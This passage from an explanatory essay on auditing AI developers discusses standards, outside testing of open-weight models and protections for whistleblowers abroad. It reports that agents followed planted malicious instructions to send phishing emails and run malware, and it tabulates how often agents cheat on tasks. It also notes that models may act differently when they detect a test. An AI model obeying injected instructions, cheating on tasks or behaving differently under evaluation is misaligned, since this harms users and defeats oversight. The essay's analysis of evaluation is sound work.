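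Technical standards are further from what an auditor needs. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that the company has procedures for identifying and handling risks. A developer could legitimately earn this certificate and still release a model that helps with most malicious requests. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules for the AI Act, but mainly for uses such as hiring and medical software.

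Experts largely agree that a developer should test for dangerous abilities before release, guard its model's weights and report accidents. They agree much less about which test results should stop a release, or whether today's tests can support such a decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. An auditor today could therefore check whether a company kept its promises and report a model's scores, but would have little basis for declaring a score too low.

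### Testing foreign models from outside

Evaluators can obtain test scores without anyone's permission. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it downloaded the weights, much as the FDA sometimes buys drugs from a pharmacy to test them. Besides the high rate of compliance with malicious requests, the center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The center also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones, especially at programming and cyber tasks.

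The center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to that point, but less capable than the leading American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat the tests. Any laboratory can do so because the weights are published.

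Private groups now also publish comparisons. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
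| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google made both the third and the last model in the table, and the gap between them is almost eightfold. An audit of the company's policies and management would have covered both models together and could easily have missed that gap. Testing each model is plainly a better way to find this kind of fault than inspecting its maker.

The percentages don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on the single tempting task described earlier, against 4.1% here, so the choice of scenario greatly affects the result. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Once a tracker is public, a developer can train its next model to do well on it, which would improve the score more than the behaviour.

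### What outside tests leave out

A tester with a customer account, or even with the weights of a released model, learns nothing about who could steal an unreleased model from the developer's computers. A model could pass every public test while the developer kept its next model on a poorly secured server.

Unreleased models are a larger gap in product testing. No outsider could have bought access to the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Outside testers also cannot see what permissions a developer gives a model it uses internally, or whether anybody reads the alerts.

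An AI developer's most dangerous model may be one that it never sells. This has no real equivalent in drugs, because a factory's most dangerous product is normally one that it sells, and a thorough programme of buying and testing would eventually reach it. Outside testing can provide much of what an auditor would learn about released models, particularly open-weight ones, but to learn about internal use, somebody has to see the developer's records or hear from its staff.

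### Whistleblowers abroad

Thakur got his $49 million under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep part of the money recovered. The law applied because public health programmes had paid for Ranbaxy's drugs. It would offer little to an engineer at a foreign AI developer that sells nothing to the government. The US government has now told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, which removes most of the purchases that could support such a lawsuit.

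Whistleblowers abroad can get American rewards more easily than American protection from retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, and in 2014 it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. The same year, an appeals court in New York dismissed the case of Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer who said Siemens had fired him for reporting bribery in China. The judges held that the American ban on retaliation did not apply to events outside the United States.

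Laws written for AI have the same limit. California's transparency act protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would extend protection nationwide. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in Hangzhou could use the European channel, but no European court could give them their job back. They might also face prosecution at home, since China's espionage and data laws could prohibit sharing a developer's internal test results with a foreign government.

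A regulator that wanted such reports would have to offer what it can deliver: anonymity, money and perhaps a visa. Money or a visa might tempt somebody to invent a scandal, and an anonymous message is hard to check. The FDA was able to follow up Thakur's allegations by sending inspectors to Ranbaxy's plants. A regulator with no access to a Chinese developer could test a claim that a published model had a hidden flaw, but it could not confirm a claim about an unreleased one.
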